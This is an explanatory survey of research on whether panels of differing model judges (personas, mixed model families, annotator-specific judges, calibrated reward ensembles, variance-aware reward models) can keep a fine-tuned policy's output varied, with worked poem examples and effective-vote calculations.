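If one judge's fixed taste narrows a model's output, using several judges with different tastes should widen it again. Random differences between judges are not enough, because they carry no information about what people want. The differences in taste also have to affect the policy, and the usual ways of combining judges remove them before they can.

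### Varying a single judge

Random label flips, like those in AlpacaFarm, add only noise. The variety this noise produces can survive fine-tuning on the winning outputs, but it is unrelated to people's tastes.

Model judges produce some of this noise themselves. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-using agents, rerunning the same judge on the same input at a temperature of 0.7 changed 6–9% of its verdicts. Such changes would be useful if they occurred mainly on pairs that people disagree about, but GPT-4o's uncertainty, at least, was only weakly related to human disagreement.

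Developers can also give one model several prompts. A common way to measure what this adds is to count effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with unrelated errors count as ten votes, and ten judges that always make the same errors count as one. However many judges the developer adds, the total can't exceed 1/ρ.

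*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data. The correlation was 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between configurations from different families. Together, the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. At a correlation of 0.53, even an unlimited number of configurations from one family would be equivalent to fewer than two.

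Prompts sometimes matter more than this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave each of five open models two prompts, one asking for the better answer and one asking for scores first. On one dataset, the same model's judgments under the two prompts shared fewer errors than the judgments of two different models did, and on another they shared more. But neither prompt represents a group of people with a particular taste, so the extra variation is mostly arbitrary.

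Persona prompts are meant to change a judge's taste by telling it to answer as a teacher or a teenager, for example. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) describes the influence of such prompts as still debated. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compared 12 combinations of models and expert personas on a text-labelling task. Labels from the same model stayed fairly similar across personas, while labels from different models with the same persona agreed less. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), adding a persona often turned a judge's preference into a tie, which weakens the original preference without creating an opposing one.

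In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues had a language model score 2,000 answers as 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. Ten other judges each scored one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity, and a small model learned to predict the persona scores from those ten. It explained 57.5% of the variance when predicting the score of one persona chosen at random for each answer, and 69.5% when predicting the average of all 14.

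Those two figures roughly indicate how much the personas differed. If the small model predicted the average equally well both times, disagreement among the personas accounted for only about 17% of the variance in individual scores (1 − 0.575/0.695). Some of that 17% may be noise. No humans scored the answers, so the experiment can't show whether the personas disagreed about the same answers that people do.

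### Panels of different models

Different models disagree with each other more than personas of a single model do, but their errors overlap heavily. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families. The table compares this panel with several that Hossain and colleagues tested, all on pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer is known to be better.

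| Panel | Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 9 | 2.0 |
| Five open models with two prompts each | 10 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 1.9 |
| Those six and five open models | 11 | 3.8 |

Using judges from different companies did little to help. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one was only 0.07, which is why the mixed panel did much better.

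More effective votes don't necessarily mean more varied taste, though. Ten judges flipping coins would count as ten effective votes, because their errors are unrelated. Some of the ten open-model judges' independence likewise came from inaccuracy. They had far more effective votes than GPT, Claude and Grok, but their majority was right on only 60% of pairs, counting ties as wrong, compared with 93% for those three.

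People seem to answer the same questions more independently of one another than models do. On three sets of questions about how sentences relate to each other, Kohli found that the nine judges were worth 2.2–2.5 independent votes. Ten simulated people, whose answers were drawn from 100 real human labels per question, were worth 4.0–5.8. Having the judges reason first reduced their number of independent votes on one set from 2.18 to 1.94.

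### What 32 judges are worth in people

Effective votes count the majority's answer as correct and every other answer as an error, which is a poor way to study taste. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, instead compared judges with the full distribution of human answers. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of the same three sets, and each of 32 models labelled every question once at temperature zero.

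The first measure is how many randomly chosen people would reproduce the human split as accurately as the panel does. Suppose 60% of people prefer a tender poem, 40% prefer another, and all 32 judges pick the tender one. The panel's shares are 100% and 0%, so its squared error is 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. The expected squared error for m random people is 0.48/m, which equals 0.32 when m is 1.5. The panel is therefore as accurate as 1.5 people, even though all its members agree.

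Their second measure is residual diversity, which is how much the judges differ in the way they depart from the human split. A judge that picks the tender poem in this example has a residual of +0.4 for tender and −0.4 for comic. Li and colleagues compared every judge's residuals with every other judge's and calculated

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²),

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities. This is the effective number again, applied to directions of disagreement in place of styles of poem. They then found how many independent draws from the human answers would give the same result.

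| Task | People needed to match the panel's accuracy on the human split | People needed to match its residual diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations, MNLI | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Sentence relations, SNLI | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Choosing an explanation, αNLI | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Toxic comments | 1.5 | 2.8 |

A panel of 32 judges fell far short of 32 independent people on both measures. The toxicity test used a different set of 32 judges and at least 50 human votes per comment, so the low result doesn't depend on one panel or one kind of question. Adding similar models wouldn't help much. Li and colleagues estimate that doubling the panel to 64 would raise the first measure by no more than 0.12 people on the three sentence tasks.

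The two measures differ because judges can differ from the human split in many ways while their average stays far from it. Li and colleagues constructed a four-judge panel in which greater residual diversity worsened the match with people. A developer who wants to reproduce a 60–40 split should therefore check the split itself.

They also reordered the answer options for one judge at a time. This changed some of its labels, but in 86 of 91 comparisons the new labels resembled the other judges' labels more than they would have if changed at random equally often. Selecting the judges carefully worked better. Starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing at most two raised residual diversity by 25–56% and slightly improved accuracy. The replacements were individually less accurate but shared fewer tendencies with the other judges.

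These experiments concern labels for sentences and comments, not preferences between long answers, and Li and colleagues did not train a policy on any of the labels.

### Learning from particular annotators

Developers can give a judge a real person's past choices instead of an invented persona. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments for *PERSONAJUDGE* from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either of two chatbot answers or stay neutral. They gave the judge up to eight of one annotator's earlier choices, sometimes with that person's spoken explanations, and had it predict the annotator's next choice.

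The best overall setup matched the annotator 58.1% of the time on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, which was 9.9 and 5.8 percentage points better than the same model without examples. Examples from that annotator also worked better than examples from someone else, so the judge learned something about individual taste.

Across settings, however, the judge was statistically no better than always predicting the person's most frequent answer. When an annotator departed from the consensus, the judge named that person's answer about 36% of the time, while random guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time. People who often disagreed with others were the hardest to imitate. A panel of such judges would therefore lose many of the minority tastes it was meant to preserve. He and colleagues measured only agreement with the annotators.

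Keeping each annotator's real labels separate avoids this loss, if people's tastes are stable enough to learn. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied two datasets in which the same four people labelled sentence pairs and explained their choices. On one dataset, a classifier identified the annotator from a single label and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it was given the average of 50 labels and explanations from the same person, it succeeded 96% of the time. Each person therefore had a consistent pattern that was hard to see in one judgment.

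Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each annotator. These versions imitated the annotators better than prompting did, and further training with DPO improved the imitation again. DPO trained each version to prefer its own annotator's response over another annotator's response to the same item, even though the other response wasn't wrong.

Some of what the models learned was writing style. Annotators differed in how long their explanations were and how often they used words like "might", and on one dataset both responses in each DPO pair had the same label, so only the explanations differed. An annotator who explains choices in a consistent style may not have equally consistent preferences between poems. Still, keeping each annotator's labels separate is the most direct way to tell lasting taste from noise, because a developer can check whether a person's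 pattern recurs on new items.

### Averaging judges or sampling one

Judges with different tastes can still produce a policy with uniform output. Suppose six of ten judges always prefer tender poems and four always prefer comic ones. If the developer averages their scores and keeps the winner, a tender poem wins every time. If one randomly chosen judge picks the winner for each prompt instead, 40% of the winners are comic. A policy fine-tuned directly on those winners can learn the 60–40 split, as it can when individual annotators pick them.

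Sampling a judge doesn't help if a later step averages the verdicts. A single reward model trained on the sampled verdicts still gives each poem one score. Drawing a new judge for every answer during reinforcement learning has the same problem, because training maximizes average reward. The best policy is the same as if the judges' scores had been averaged, and the random draws only make training noisier.

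Sprejer and colleagues encountered this in their persona experiment. For a model trained to minimize squared error, the best prediction of a random persona's score is the average of all the personas' scores. The combined judge therefore learned to predict the same single score from both versions of their training data. The fit improved with averaged scores because averaging had removed the disagreement.

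A developer can keep varied tastes in the output by fine-tuning directly on each judge's picks, telling the policy whose taste to follow, or training several policies and choosing one at random for each request.

### Calibrated reward ensembles

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, developed the last of these options. Their method doesn't need to know who gave each label:

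1. Collect several labels for each pair of answers, and record the share of people who prefer each answer.
2. Train one reward model to fit those shares as closely as possible.
3. Train another on the error that remains, and adjust the weights on all the models so far. Repeat until the fit stops improving.
4. Fine-tune a separate policy against each reward model.
5. For each request, pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight and return its answer.

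The aim is pairwise calibration, which means that for every prompt and pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer answer A should equal the share of people who prefer A. The size of each model's preference doesn't matter. The ensemble is approximately calibrated if the average squared difference between that weight and that share is small.

Two reward models are enough to reproduce a 60–40 split. One gives tender poems 1 point and comic poems 0, and has a weight of 0.6. The other gives the opposite scores and has a weight of 0.4. The starting model writes both styles equally often. The table shows the share of tender poems when a developer averages the two rewards into one, and when the developer trains two policies and samples between them.

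| β | One policy, averaged reward | Two policies, sampled 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 60% |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | 60% |

Strong training removes comic poems from the single policy but brings the pair of policies closer to the human split. Each policy in the pair writes almost entirely in its own style, so the variety comes from choosing between them, and a user who stays with one policy would not see it.

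Calibration on pairs doesn't determine how often each style ranks first when there are three or more. Suppose people split evenly on every pair of tender, comic and nostalgic poems. An ensemble with all six possible rankings, equally weighted, would put each style first a third of the time. An ensemble with only two rankings, tender–comic–nostalgic and the reverse, would also match the even split on every pair, but its policies would never favor comic poems. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise labels can't resolve this, and suggest asking people to rank larger sets of answers.

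They tested the method on four datasets, three with human labels and one with scores from models. Ensembles of only two to four reward models matched the recorded splits better than any single reward model could when judged just by which answer it preferred. That is fairly easy to beat, because a single model judged this way must assign 100% to one side of every split, while an ordinary reward model's probabilities can express a 60–40 split.

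Halpern and colleagues also had each reward model rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings differed. This suggests that policies trained on these reward models would differ too, but they did not train those policies or measure their output. Some of the differences may also be noise, because a reward model trained on the remaining errors of earlier ones may partly be fitting chance differences in who voted.

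### Rewards that record variance

A cheaper approach keeps one reward model but has it predict a range of scores for each answer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' model did. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained a model to give every answer a mean score r and a standard deviation s. The probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is then

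Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A split near 50–50 can now mean that two answers are equally good or that people disagree strongly about them. Soft labels in the standard reward model only bring the two scores closer together.

Comparisons alone can't determine r and s, because doubling both for every answer leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore added rough labels showing whether each answer is above a low standard of quality and whether it is above a high one. Another reward model or a model judge supplied these labels, so they can reintroduce a judge's preferences.

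Recording the disagreement doesn't make the policy reproduce it. Suppose scores for each tender poem have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while scores for each comic poem have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1. If the developer uses the mean, every comic poem outscores every tender one. If the developer uses the score that a poem has an 80% chance of exceeding, tender poems get 0.33 and comic ones get −0.24. Under either rule, one kind of poem always wins, and the second rule penalizes comic poems because people disagree about them.

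In best-of-n selection, Fang and colleagues got better results with cautious scores of this second kind. They judged the results with another reward model, UltraRM-13B, and did not measure variety. Since that model also gives each answer one score, its scores can't show how well a policy serves people with different tastes.

### What a direct test would need

None of these studies trained policies on varied judges and then measured the variety of the policies' output. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* measured variety after training, but only one judge gave the rewards. Earle and colleagues did not train any model on the images their personas chose.

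A direct test could train one policy on a panel's averaged scores and a separate policy on each member's scores, then compare how varied the averaged policy's output is with how varied a random mix of the members' policies' output is. The test would also need a control that randomly flips one judge's labels to create several sets that differ from each other as much as the panel members' labels do, then trains a separate policy on each set. If a mix of output from these control policies were as varied as the mix from the members' policies, the panel's differences in taste would not explain the added variety.
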